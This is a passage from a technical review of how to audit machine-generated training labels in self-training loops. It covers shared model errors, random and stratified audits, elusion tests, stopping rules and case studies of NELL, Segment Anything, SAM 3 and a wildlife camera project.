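Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found even less benefit from active learning. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using up to 530 labels and repeating each test ten times. None of their four selection methods reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or from a language model. Entropy sampling came closest, with an average score over the rounds of 0.658 with human labels, compared with 0.647 for random selection. A language model had already filtered the comments for relevance, which probably reduced the benefit of active learning. The difference could be larger in an unfiltered pool with few relevant comments.

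*Large Language Model Hacking* compared ways of choosing which texts people label when the aim is to draw statistical conclusions from the data. Choosing texts at random, choosing those the model labelled with low confidence and using active learning gave similar results. The choice of method mattered less than how the researchers then used the human labels.

Disagreements also include many items with no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people mainly on texts where people also disagreed with each other, so a high rate of disagreement does not necessarily mean a high rate of error. Experts who review disagreements may spend much of their time on ambiguous items, though this can still be worthwhile if it leads to clearer instructions, as He and colleagues intended.

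### Mistakes that models share

Disagreement sampling fails when the models are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

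p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, they both accept the same 1%, and checking their disagreements catches 90% of each model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, they both accept the same 3.5%, and checking disagreements catches only 65%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, checking only disagreements would have exposed just 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the type of classifier.

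Using models from different families helped very little. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, under the formula, two inaccurate models will often be wrong together by chance, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that part of the shared error.

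Other tests found that models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different providers confidently make the same errors, but its sample had only 46 questions. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

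Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the dataset, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes. A company could use the same check by asking its models whether an advert makes a medical claim and, separately, whether it makes none. But the check would not detect the error if both models consistently missed the medical claim in a herbal testimonial.

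Sending people low-confidence items has much the same weakness as sending them disagreements. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiment, classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with a confidence above 0.90. For classifiers trained on a language model's labels, the share was 11% to 39%. A team that reviewed only uncertain items would therefore miss a larger share of the errors after switching to the language model's labels, even if the classifier made fewer errors overall.

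### What a random audit can find

In a random audit, people check a random sample of all the labels, including those on which every model agreed. Suppose a system has accepted 10,000 labels because its models agreed on them, and 200 of these (2%) are wrong. Disagreement sampling finds none of the 200, however many disputed items people check. A random audit of 300 accepted labels should contain about six of them, and the chance that it contains none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or less than one in 400.

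If an audit of n random items finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 items the limit is about 1%, because a dataset with 1% errors would produce a clean audit only 5% of the time. The limit is nearly the same whether the dataset has ten thousand labels or ten million.

This arithmetic is much less reassuring for rare errors, as the table shows.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Errors expected in 300 | Chance of finding none |
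|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.6% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |

The 60 mislabelled herbal testimonials make up 0.6% of the 10,000 adverts, so an audit of 300 would miss them all about one time in six. Even if reviewers found one or two, they might dismiss them as random errors.

A stratified sample is better for this purpose. The team divides the data into groups and audits each group separately. Suppose 400 of the adverts are for herbal remedies, including all 60 testimonials. A simple random audit of 300 adverts would include only about 12 herbal ones. An audit of 100 herbal adverts would find about 15 errors, enough to reveal a problem with the category. To estimate the overall error rate, the team has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size.

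Stratified audits require checking many more items if every group needs its own guarantee. To show that the error rate is below about 1% in each of ten groups, the team has to check 300 items per group, or 3,000 in all, and find no errors. A limit of 5% takes about 60 per group, or 600 in all. The team also has to choose groups that separate the errors from everything else, which is hard when nobody knows what the errors are. Grouping by product type would work for the testimonials, but grouping by the advertiser's country might not.

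### Testing the discarded pile

Lawyers have long faced this problem when they use a model to rank or sort large collections of documents in search of evidence, because nobody reads most of the documents the model rejects. An elusion test checks a random sample of the rejected documents for relevant ones. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent case over neck-worn fans in which the parties disagreed about whether one party had handed over enough emails. A special master appointed to oversee the dispute worked with them on an order that required that party to redo some of its document production and run an elusion test.

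Lawyers can easily misread the result. The advert classifier that finds 300 of 500 false claims and wrongly flags 200 other adverts leaves 200 false claims among the 9,500 adverts it discards. The elusion rate is 2.1%, which sounds low, but the classifier has missed 40% of the false claims. An estimate from a sample is also imprecise; if 300 discarded adverts contain six false claims, the 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the classifier's recall could be anywhere from about 42% to 81%.

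*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have already read, both those they marked relevant and those they rejected. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, the elusion test doesn't count it as a miss. The equivalent in a labelling loop is a wrong label that a person has verified, which an audit of pseudo-labels alone would not check.

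Measuring recall directly takes far more labels. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points may take a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, the sample has to contain about 38,500 documents in total. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* gives this burden as one reason lawyers increasingly prefer elusion tests.

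Repeating the test until it passes makes it unreliable, because each attempt is another chance to draw a clean sample by luck. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which a team stops if the sample contains no relevant documents, and otherwise adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and tests again. A pile in which 1% of documents are relevant passes a test of 300 documents about 5% of the time. If the team tests the same unchanged pile ten times, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% over ten tests would require about 530 documents in each sample, with none of them relevant. Every test also needs a fresh sample, because the model has already trained on the previous one.

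### Statistical and heuristic stopping rules

Researchers screening articles for a systematic review have to decide when to stop reading the ranked list. Heuristic rules tell them to stop at a sign that the search seems complete, such as a long run of irrelevant articles. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) develops statistical rules for this task, which are based on the calculated risk of having missed too many relevant articles.

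Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, tested three heuristic rules in 35,000 simulated screenings of five completed reviews. None was reliable:

- Estimating the number of relevant articles from an initial sample, and stopping once the screeners had found that many, worked properly in only 2% of simulations. It stopped too early in 58% and set an unreachable target in the other 40%.
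- Stopping after a run of irrelevant articles had no suitable length. The longest gap between two relevant articles averaged 2% of the collection in one review and 31% in another, and the longest in any simulation was 61%.
- Stopping after a fixed share of the collection failed because the share needed to find everything averaged 2.9% in one review and 76.9% in another.

Kempny and colleagues also describe a real project that stopped after 100 irrelevant articles in a row, leaving more than 32,000 unread. The researchers later checked the reference lists of the articles they had included and found more relevant articles among the unread ones.

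Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 statistical and heuristic methods on 81 datasets. Only CMH, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method, reliably met its recall target, and it stopped later than necessary. Another statistical method was usually safe, but it stopped too early in some simulations and never stopped in about half. A statistical basis therefore does not guarantee good performance. Müller-Hansen co-wrote the comparison, so an independent test of CMH would be useful.

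A simple version of such a test shows why screeners who follow a safe rule stop late. Suppose they have found 95 relevant articles, 2,000 remain unread, and the target is 95% recall. If they have missed the target, at least six relevant articles remain. To rule this out with 95% confidence, they would have to read nearly 800 of the unread articles, chosen at random, and find no relevant ones.

Readers of many published reviews cannot judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded articles automatically, and 57 did not state a stopping rule.

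### How often to audit

These simulations are about when to end a single screening. They don't show how often a team should audit a loop that keeps retraining, where an undetected error can spread to later models between audits.

Small, frequent audits tend to catch a new problem sooner than large, infrequent ones. Suppose an error starts to affect 2% of labels, and the team can check 300 labels every ten rounds. If it checks 30 in each round, it has a 45% chance of finding an example each time, and finds the first after 2.2 rounds on average. If it checks all 300 in every tenth round, it will almost certainly find several, but the average wait is 5.5 rounds. However, a single error in a batch of 30 isn't enough to estimate how common the problem is. Pooling the ten small audits gives a better estimate, provided the error rate has stayed about the same.

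The best interval between audits also depends on how quickly errors spread through the loop and how much work it takes to remove them. A team could begin with frequent audits and space them out if the error rate stays low, but this is a judgement until someone compares schedules on real loops.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

An audit can also correct a statistic calculated from the model's labels. Prediction-powered inference does this by using a random human-labelled sample to estimate the model's bias. For an average or a proportion, its basic estimator is

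average of the model's labels on all items + average of (human label − model's label) on the audited items

Suppose a classifier flags 4% of adverts as making false medical claims. In a random audit of 300 adverts, people find nine with false claims that it missed and three that it wrongly flagged. The corrected estimate of the share making false claims is 4% + (9 − 3)/300, or 6%.

The correction uses human labels efficiently because it estimates only the model's errors, which usually vary less than the labels themselves. In this example, the standard error is 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for an estimate from the 300 human labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 430 of them, so the correction needs about 30% fewer. With evenly split categories and a model that is 96% accurate, it would need about 84% fewer. The correction improves the estimated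 total but does not identify which unaudited labels are wrong, so those errors stay in the training data unless someone looks for them.

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested two corrections of this general kind in studies that compare groups of texts. When researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found differences that the true labels did not support in 30% to 38% of cases. That rate should have been only 5%. One corrected method reduced it to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, corrected methods increased the share of real differences that were missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and ignoring the model's labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

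### Choosing an audit sample with the help of models

A random audit of 50 or 100 items can be unrepresentative by chance. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this risk when people audit a language model that scores texts. They first have other language models score all the texts and measure how well the audited model agrees with those models overall. They then draw 20 random subsets, and people label only the one on which this agreement is closest to the overall figure.

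Across 15 datasets, the method's estimates of how well the model agreed with people had an average error 18.7% lower than estimates from a random subset. It needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, that would save $1,041.67 in experts' time.

In return, Unell and colleagues give up the guarantee that the estimate is right on average. Their method assumes that a subset that represents the model's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with people. Mistakes that all the models share don't affect which examples are chosen, so the method doesn't help find them. The 3/n rule assumes a purely random sample. Importance weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection, but only if the team knows those chances.

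### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a language model's labels can stand in for people's. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person and check, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others.
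2. Test whether the model does at least as well as the person, after an allowance in its favour because human labels cost more.
3. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests.
4. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones and passed the test on eight of the datasets.

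The test is weak protection against rare errors. A sample of 100 adverts would contain about five false claims and probably no herbal testimonials. With an allowance of 0.1, even a classifier that never flagged an advert would usually pass against reviewers who miss 10% of false claims and wrongly flag 2% of other adverts. It would do worse than the reviewers on the few false claims but slightly better on the other adverts, leaving an overall deficit of only about 0.02. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified test for unbalanced categories, which would be the right one here. *Large Language Model Hacking* also found that passing the test does not guarantee correct conclusions from the model's labels. In a loop, a pass applies only to the version tested, and the next round produces a new model.

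### Labelling blind

These audit calculations assume that people recognise the errors they are shown. Suppose checkers who see the model's labels catch only 31% of the shared errors, the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught figures that broke the reporting rules. An audit of 300 items from the set with 2% errors would then find no errors about one time in six, instead of less than one time in 400. A clean result would put the upper limit on the true error rate at about 3%, not 1%.

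Blind labelling prevents the model from influencing the checker's answer, but the checker can still make mistakes. It can also make the model look much less accurate. When Hakimi and colleagues had crowd workers label comments from scratch, the workers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile with its better set of questions. Some of the rejected labels may have been right, since the workers often disagreed with one another. An expert who labelled 120 comments without seeing the workers' answers agreed with the majority on 88%.

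Blind labelling doesn't correct bias in how items are chosen. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) built a test set partly from items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with existing labels, and later tested Claude on it. The annotators first labelled the items without seeing any model's output, which kept Claude from influencing their answers. But the paper acknowledges that Claude had still influenced which items were in the test.

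People can also label blind and see the model's suggestions afterwards. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an annotator labelled 40 public comments, then saw four language models' labels and could keep the original label, adopt one of theirs or write a new one. This produces an independent label for measuring the model and a revised one that may be better for training. The test illustrates the procedure, but one annotator and 40 comments are too few to establish how much it improves labels.

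The main drawback of these safeguards is the time they take. Fort and Sagot's annotators took three to four and a half times as long to label sentences from scratch as to correct a good program's output. For simple tasks, an audit can still be inexpensive. Hakimi and colleagues paid about eight cents per human label, so 300 labels would cost about $25. But Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists.

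A project can save time by labelling only some items blind. If blind labelling takes three times as long as checking the model's labels, doing it for a random 10% of items adds 20% to the total time. Comparing the two groups also shows how much the model's suggestions influence people. Suppose people disagree with the model on 8% of the blind items but change only 3% of the labels they can see. Because the blind items were chosen at random, the five-point gap shows the effect of seeing the suggestion. With 1,000 blind items, the margin of error on the 8% is less than two points. With 100, it is more than five points, which is too wide to be sure that there is a gap.

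### Planted errors and hidden test items

A planted error is a wrong suggestion that the project deliberately puts in front of a checker. The share that checkers catch gives an estimate of how many real errors they miss:

estimated real errors = real errors corrected / share of planted errors caught

If a checker corrects 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) and 42 real ones, the data originally contained an estimated 42/0.7 = 60 real errors, of which an estimated 18 remain.

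The estimate is accurate only if checkers catch planted errors about as often as real ones. Suppose a team plants typing mistakes and checkers catch 82% of them, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but the model makes 100 errors of the kind that checkers catch only 31% of the time. Checkers would correct 31 of these, and the formula would give a total of 38 instead of 100. It is therefore better to plant real errors from earlier blind audits than invented ones. The team also has to remove every planted error before training, or those left in will add to the errors in the training data.

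Hidden gold items look like ordinary items, but the project already knows their correct labels. If annotators see them without the model's suggestion, the items test whether annotators can do the task, but not whether the model's answer would sway them. If every suggestion is correct, the items can't distinguish a careful checker from one who approves everything. In Zuniga and colleagues' audit, three raters confirmed 98.1% of the labels they saw and rejected none. The audit covered every type of fault and included 46 fault-free records as controls, but the researchers do not report planting any false labels. The raters may well have been careful, but including a few deliberately wrong labels would have made the result much stronger evidence.

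## Observation of systems that ran such loops

Most experiments so far used data that people had already labelled and ended after a set number of rounds. Some organisations have run similar loops on new data, in one case for years. Their records include events that few experimenters would think to plan, such as a species returning to a national park or an ordinary word turning out to have a second meaning. But the organisations rarely ran a second copy of the system without the feedback, so if accuracy falls, the cause may be the model's own mistakes, harder material, new software or a change in how much people helped.

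### NELL's first 66 rounds

The fullest record comes from NELL, the web-reading system at Carnegie Mellon University, which started in January 2010 and was still running almost five years later. Carlson and colleagues gave it 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each came with 10 to 15 examples, and NELL had to find more by reading the web. Its cycle had three steps:

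1. Four programs propose new facts. One learns wordings that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another searches lists and tables on web pages, a third judges phrases by their form, such as their last word, and a fourth infers new relations from known ones.
2. A fifth program decides which proposals to accept as "beliefs". It accepts a proposal if one program gives it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs make the same proposal with less confidence. It turns down anything that already belongs to an incompatible category.
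3. The programs retrain on the enlarged set of beliefs.

The wording program calculates its probabilities as

1 − 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of learned wordings that point to the proposal. Four wordings give 0.94, which is enough for acceptance without support from another program. The formula treats each wording as separate evidence, even if all four come from the same earlier mistake.

Yarowsky's method and CEAL could drop a label that later looked doubtful, but the first version of NELL never withdrew a belief it had accepted.

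One of NELL's errors began with a correct belief, that "cookies" are a baked good. The wording program found "cookies" in the pattern "X are enabled in", which is typical of writing about web browsers, and adopted the pattern as a sign of a baked good. The pattern then led it to "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a computer. The word-form program also gave "persistent cookies" a high probability because the phrase ends in "cookies". Since both programs supported this classification, NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good.

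Carlson and colleagues had chosen programs that they expected to make unrelated errors, so that agreement between them would be good evidence. Here, both programs had learned from the same belief. Someone checking NELL's beliefs one by one would have found nothing wrong until the last step, but someone reading the phrase "X are enabled in" would have seen the problem earlier. But during the run, people checked only the inference rules, and NELL accepted fewer than 1% of its beliefs from those rules alone. "Persistent cookies" then stayed among the training examples for later rounds.

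After 67 days and 66 rounds, NELL had accepted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues sampled 100 of these at random from each third of the run, and several people judged whether each was true. The last column of the table applies the resulting error rates to all the new beliefs.

| Rounds | New beliefs | Precision | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
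| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Samples of 100 give margins of error of 6 to 10 percentage points, too small to explain the overall fall. The number of new beliefs fell by only 14% between the first and last thirds, so someone who watched NELL's output without checking it would have seen little sign of trouble.

Carlson and colleagues give two causes for the decline in NELL's precision. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed more accurate programs to reach the same precision. NELL also trained on its own mistakes, which led it to make more. The "cookies" error shows that the second cause was present, but not how much of the decline it explains. To measure that, the researchers could have frozen a copy of NELL after round 22, let it keep reading without retraining, and compared the two systems on equally difficult facts.

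The decline was also uneven. Carlson and colleagues took smaller samples from 14 categories and relations, and nine still had precision above 90% in the last third of the run. But new entries for card games went from 40% correct to 20% and then to none, while their number rose from 552 in the middle third to 2,472 in the last. Spam from casino websites had produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The card games category may account for about 8% of all the wrong beliefs in the last 22 rounds.

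Most of NELL's new card-game entries were wrong from the start. Feng and colleagues' analysis predicts that retraining will fail in this situation, although NELL does not meet their idealised assumptions. Precision also fell in a case where it had started high, dropping from 88% to 44% for the trophies that teams had won.

### The 2015 evaluation of NELL

By November 2014, NELL had completed 886 rounds and held about 89 million beliefs, 2 million of them with high confidence. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system now had more programs, including one that used images, and could now remove old beliefs. Visitors to a public website could also tell it which beliefs were wrong.

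Mitchell and colleagues tested ten saved sets of NELL's beliefs, from rounds 166 to 886. They retrained its programs on each set, ran them on the same huge collection of web text, and checked a selection of the predictions by hand, making about 11,000 judgements across 31 categories and relations. With the latest beliefs, the ten top-ranked predictions for each category or relation were right 85% of the time, and accuracy generally rose over the years.

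NELL's precision figures of 57% and, later, 85% measure different things, so they don't show that its precision recovered. The 57% comes from a random sample of everything NELL had newly accepted, while the 85% covers only its top predictions. If a category has 1,000 predictions, of which the top ten are all right and half of the rest are wrong, its precision is 100% by the later measure and 50.5% by the earlier one. The later figure also gives every category equal weight, so a large number of wrong entries in the card game category would count no more than a few.

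The ten versions in the later test also read the same text, which still contained easy facts, whereas each third of the first run started with fewer easy facts left than the one before. The later test therefore largely removes the depletion of easy facts, one of the two causes that Carlson and colleagues could not separate, and suggests that years of self-training did not ruin NELL's ability to read. But it starts at round 166, a hundred rounds after the decline in the first run, so it cannot show what happened in between. NELL's best predictions may also have improved while the beliefs it was adding became less reliable.

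The test also does not show that self-labelling caused the improvement, because the later sets of beliefs reflected human corrections and new programs as well as NELL's own labels.

Human corrections may help such loops. Over 58 months, people marked NELL's beliefs as wrong 85,088 times, roughly once for every thousand beliefs it held at the end. They gave 31% of all their feedback in the 67 rounds up to round 166. The version from round 166 did better than those from rounds 261 to 731, and Mitchell and colleagues think the feedback probably raised accuracy temporarily. If they are right, the effect wore off as the loop continued with fewer corrections. However, this was a single burst of feedback early in the project, and no copy of NELL ran without it. The people giving feedback also changed, from mostly project members in the first two years to more outside visitors later.

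As in 2010, accuracy varied widely between categories. More than 95% of the top 1,000 predictions were right for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half were right for authors in machine learning. Many of the people wrongly placed in that category were computer scientists from other fields. Mitchell and colleagues expect that adding neighbouring categories, such as authors in human–computer interaction, would help by supplying negative examples.

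NELL also made an error similar to the one about cookies. It correctly classified "quarterback" and "first base" as positions in sports teams, but it came to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions too. Mitchell and colleagues say that NELL had no easy way to detect that most such phrases are unrelated to sport.

This error illustrates a wider problem. NELL learns by making its programs' answers more consistent with one another, using over a million constraints. It can detect whether its answers are consistent but not whether they are true. Mitchell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent is sure to become more correct as well. Some condition is necessary, since language models trained on their own majority answers became almost perfectly consistent while their accuracy collapsed. Mitchell and colleagues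 regard the work by Platanios and colleagues on estimating errors from agreement as one step towards an answer.

### Segment Anything: from clicks to automatic masks

Meta's Segment Anything models mark the area each object covers in a picture, called its mask. The web has few ready-made masks to train on, so Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (*Segment Anything*, 2023) built a loop in which the model helped people make masks and then trained on them. They call this three-stage loop a data engine.

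| Stage | What people did | Masks added | Human time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | Clicked on objects and corrected the model's masks | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
| Semi-automatic | Marked out objects the model had left out | 5.9 million | 34 seconds |
| Fully automatic | Nothing | 1.1 billion | none |

Meta first trained the model on public datasets, then retrained it six times during the first stage and five times during the second. In the second stage, annotators received images already marked with the masks the model was confident in, and they added masks for the remaining objects. Their time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because these objects were harder, not because the model had got worse. As with NELL's precision, time per mask depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of what is left.

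In the third stage, the model proposed masks for 1,024 points on each of 11 million pictures. Filters kept a mask if the model was confident in it and if its shape barely changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly. Both filters rely on the model's own output, so they would keep a wrong mask if the model was confident in it and its shape was stable. Kirillov and colleagues report that human ratings, which are evidence from outside the loop, confirmed the quality of the masks. Meta then used the masks to train the model.

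The first Segment Anything also avoided one source of drift. Its annotators did not name the objects they marked, so the model could not learn to misapply a name, as NELL did with "baked good". It only had to find the boundaries between objects, which are often visible in the image.

*SAM 2* (2024) extended the method to video. The model's automatic masks joined the dataset if they were tagged "satisfactory", and annotators corrected a sample of the unsatisfactory ones. To check that quality held up as the model did more of the work, the researchers compared later masks with those from the first phase, when annotators had carefully marked every frame by hand. A later mask passed if its overlap with the earlier one was more than 75% of the area the two covered together. Because the first-phase masks stayed fixed as the model improved, this check could have revealed a gradual shift that comparisons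 between successive models would miss.

### AI verifiers in SAM 3

The third version, released in November 2025, uses object names again. A user types a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and the model marks every matching object. The training data therefore has to link each phrase to every object it describes. If a picture shows three buses but has only two masks, the model learns to treat the third bus as if it didn't match the phrase.

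Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a data engine that handles one picture and one phrase at a time:

1. One AI model proposes a phrase, and another proposes masks for it.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
3. A verifier decides whether the accepted masks cover every matching object in the picture.
4. If they do, the labels go into the dataset. If they do not, a person adds, removes or redraws masks.

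In the first phase of the project, people did all the checking and produced labels for 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases. Meta then trained versions of its Llama 3.2 model on these judgements to serve as verifiers. The second phase added 122 million pairs and the third added 19.5 million. Meta retrained SAM 3 thirteen times over those two phases. The fourth phase covered video, and people still verified all the data. Meta also used the mature system to label another 39 million pictures without human involvement.

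To test the AI verifiers, Carion and colleagues used items that several people had judged. They set aside one person's answer and treated the majority of the others as correct, much as in the test by Calderon and colleagues. On mask quality, the AI verifiers matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for the person. On whether any objects were missing, the verifiers matched it 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the person.

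These results show that the AI verifiers were about as good as one person at predicting what other people would decide. They are weaker evidence about errors that most people overlook. A program that always gave the most common human answer would beat most individuals on this test, even if that answer was sometimes wrong. People also judged masks that a model had already drawn, so anchoring could have influenced the answers used as ground truth.

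The AI verifiers added information that SAM 3 lacked. On a test set with fresh human labels, SAM 3 scored 54.0 on its own and 62.3 when the verifiers filtered its output, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people. Yi and colleagues attribute the early gains from filtering to such outside information. In SAM 3's case, it came from the human judgements in the verifiers' training data and from whatever Llama had already learned.

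### Where the time went

Carion and colleagues compared four ways of labelling the same pictures of food and drink. The table gives the average human time in seconds for one picture and one phrase.

| Method | All phrases | Object in the picture | Object not in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mark everything themselves | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| People start from the model's masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
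| People verify, then correct | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| AI verifies, then people correct | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Showing people the model's masks saved almost no time. Splitting the work into separate checks saved a good deal, and handing those checks to AI verifiers then cut the time from 50 seconds to 23, more than doubling the speed. About three quarters of the saving from the verifiers came from phrases for objects that were not in the picture, which made up 88.5% of the data. If half the phrases had described something in the picture, the verifiers would have made the work only about 1.5 times as fast.

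Annotators took 40% longer to label video when they started from the model's proposals than when they worked from scratch, but they marked 9% more objects. Proposals can therefore help annotators notice things even when they don't save time.

Carion and colleagues infer that all four methods for labelling images gave labels of similar quality, because the AI verifiers were about as accurate as people on average. This is less certain for the food and drink test, because neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on that subject. The paper reports that AI verifiers are usually worse than people at checking for missing objects in a new subject area, but catch up after a few thousand human-labelled examples from that area.

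To measure quality more directly, Carion and colleagues again kept food and drink out of the training data, then trained SAM 3 on one of three sets of labels: the model's unchecked labels, labels that AI had verified, and labels that people had verified and corrected. Unchecked labels helped a little but stayed far behind the others. AI-verified labels did slightly worse than human-checked ones at first and caught up as the amount of data grew. They caught up only when the new data made up half of the training set and high-quality general data the other half. With the new data alone, all three sets gave worse results, and the AI-verified labels fell further behind the human-checked ones. Elezi and colleagues also kept human labels in at least half of every batch when they trained their object detector on its own labels.

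In another comparison, a model trained only on existing outside datasets scored 23.7. Adding the 1.7 billion pairs that AI had labelled without people raised the score to 32.8, while adding the 146 million pairs from the main data engine instead raised it to 45.5. With both, the score was 47.4. Human correction probably explains part of the difference between the two additions, but the main dataset also drew on a wider range of pictures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of correction.

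### What people still check in SAM 3

In SAM 3's data engine, people still correct pictures with missing masks, reject phrases too vague to label, supply examples from new subject areas and verify the video data. Most of this work concerns cases that the AI verifiers have flagged or cannot yet handle. Masks that the AI verifiers wrongly approve enter the dataset without human review. If SAM 3 left out a yellow bus and the verifier missed the error, the next model would be trained to leave out similar buses. A random audit of approved labels would show how often this happens, which cannot be determined from the verifiers' average accuracy.

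The main test set is the best independent check. Three people made masks for each phrase that might apply to a picture, without seeing SAM 3's output, and SAM 3 scored 54.1, about 74% of the estimated human level. The annotators used the first Segment Anything model to draw their masks, so the exact outlines may favour later models in the same family, as in the parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues. But people decided which objects matched the phrase, and a drift in meaning would appear in the choice of objects.

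The human level depends on how it is calculated. On phrases with three sets of masks, people scored 76.2 against one another when the researchers picked the two most similar sets, and 55.5 when they picked two at random. Carion and colleagues gave SAM 3 the same advantage by comparing its masks with whichever human set fitted best, so the 74% is a reasonable comparison. But it measures how good the finished model is, not how many of its training labels are wrong.

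### A random check on wildlife photographs

A wildlife project in Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park checked the labels it had accepted from its model. Motion-triggered cameras there take pictures faster than people can label them. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to identify the species, accepted its confident answers as pseudo-labels and had people label the rest.

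Miao and colleagues first simulated two periods of data collection with pictures that people had already labelled. In the second period, the model was confident about 78.7% of the new training pictures and right about 92.4% of those. After retraining on its confident predictions as pseudo-labels and on human labels for the other 21.3%, it reached an average accuracy of 77.2% across species. A standard method that used human labels for every new picture reached 75.8%. The model also used a technique for learning rare species, so its higher accuracy may not be due to the pseudo-labels. Without any new human labels, it reached only 69.2%.

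Miao and colleagues then ran the system on 623,333 new, unlabelled pictures. It gave confident answers for 78.7% of them, roughly 490,000. Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 confident answers and found that 88.6% were right. This implies about 56,000 wrong labels among the confident answers, with a 95% interval from about 46,000 to 66,000.

The 88.6% is lower than the 92.4% from the simulation, and the gap is too large to be sampling error in the 1,000 pictures. The park may have changed by the time the new pictures were taken. The simulation would have missed such a change because it divided older pictures between its two "periods" at random. The paper says that the experts "confirmed" the model's answers, so they may have seen them. If so, anchoring could have made even 88.6% too high.

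The new pictures included two species absent from the model's training data: leopards, which had returned to the park on their own, and African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced. The model marked 20 of the 24 wild dog pictures and four of the five leopard pictures as uncertain, so people would review them. It gave the other five confident labels, all of them wrong. A random audit of 1,000 pictures had only about a 1% chance of including any of those five. The audit gave a good estimate of the overall error rate but was almost useless for finding the rarest errors, which may matter most in this project.

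Miao and colleagues recommend repeating the random check at each update to catch any increase in confident mistakes. They retrained the model only once in their simulation, so their figures can't show whether such mistakes build up over many rounds.

### Search results at Dropbox

Dropbox uses a language model to produce training labels for Dash, its tool for searching a company's documents. In *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, Meyerzon (2026) explains that people rate a small set of search results from 1 to 5, and engineers adjust the language model's instructions until its ratings are close enough to the human ratings. The language model then rates about 100 times as many results, and a smaller model learns from those ratings how to rank documents.

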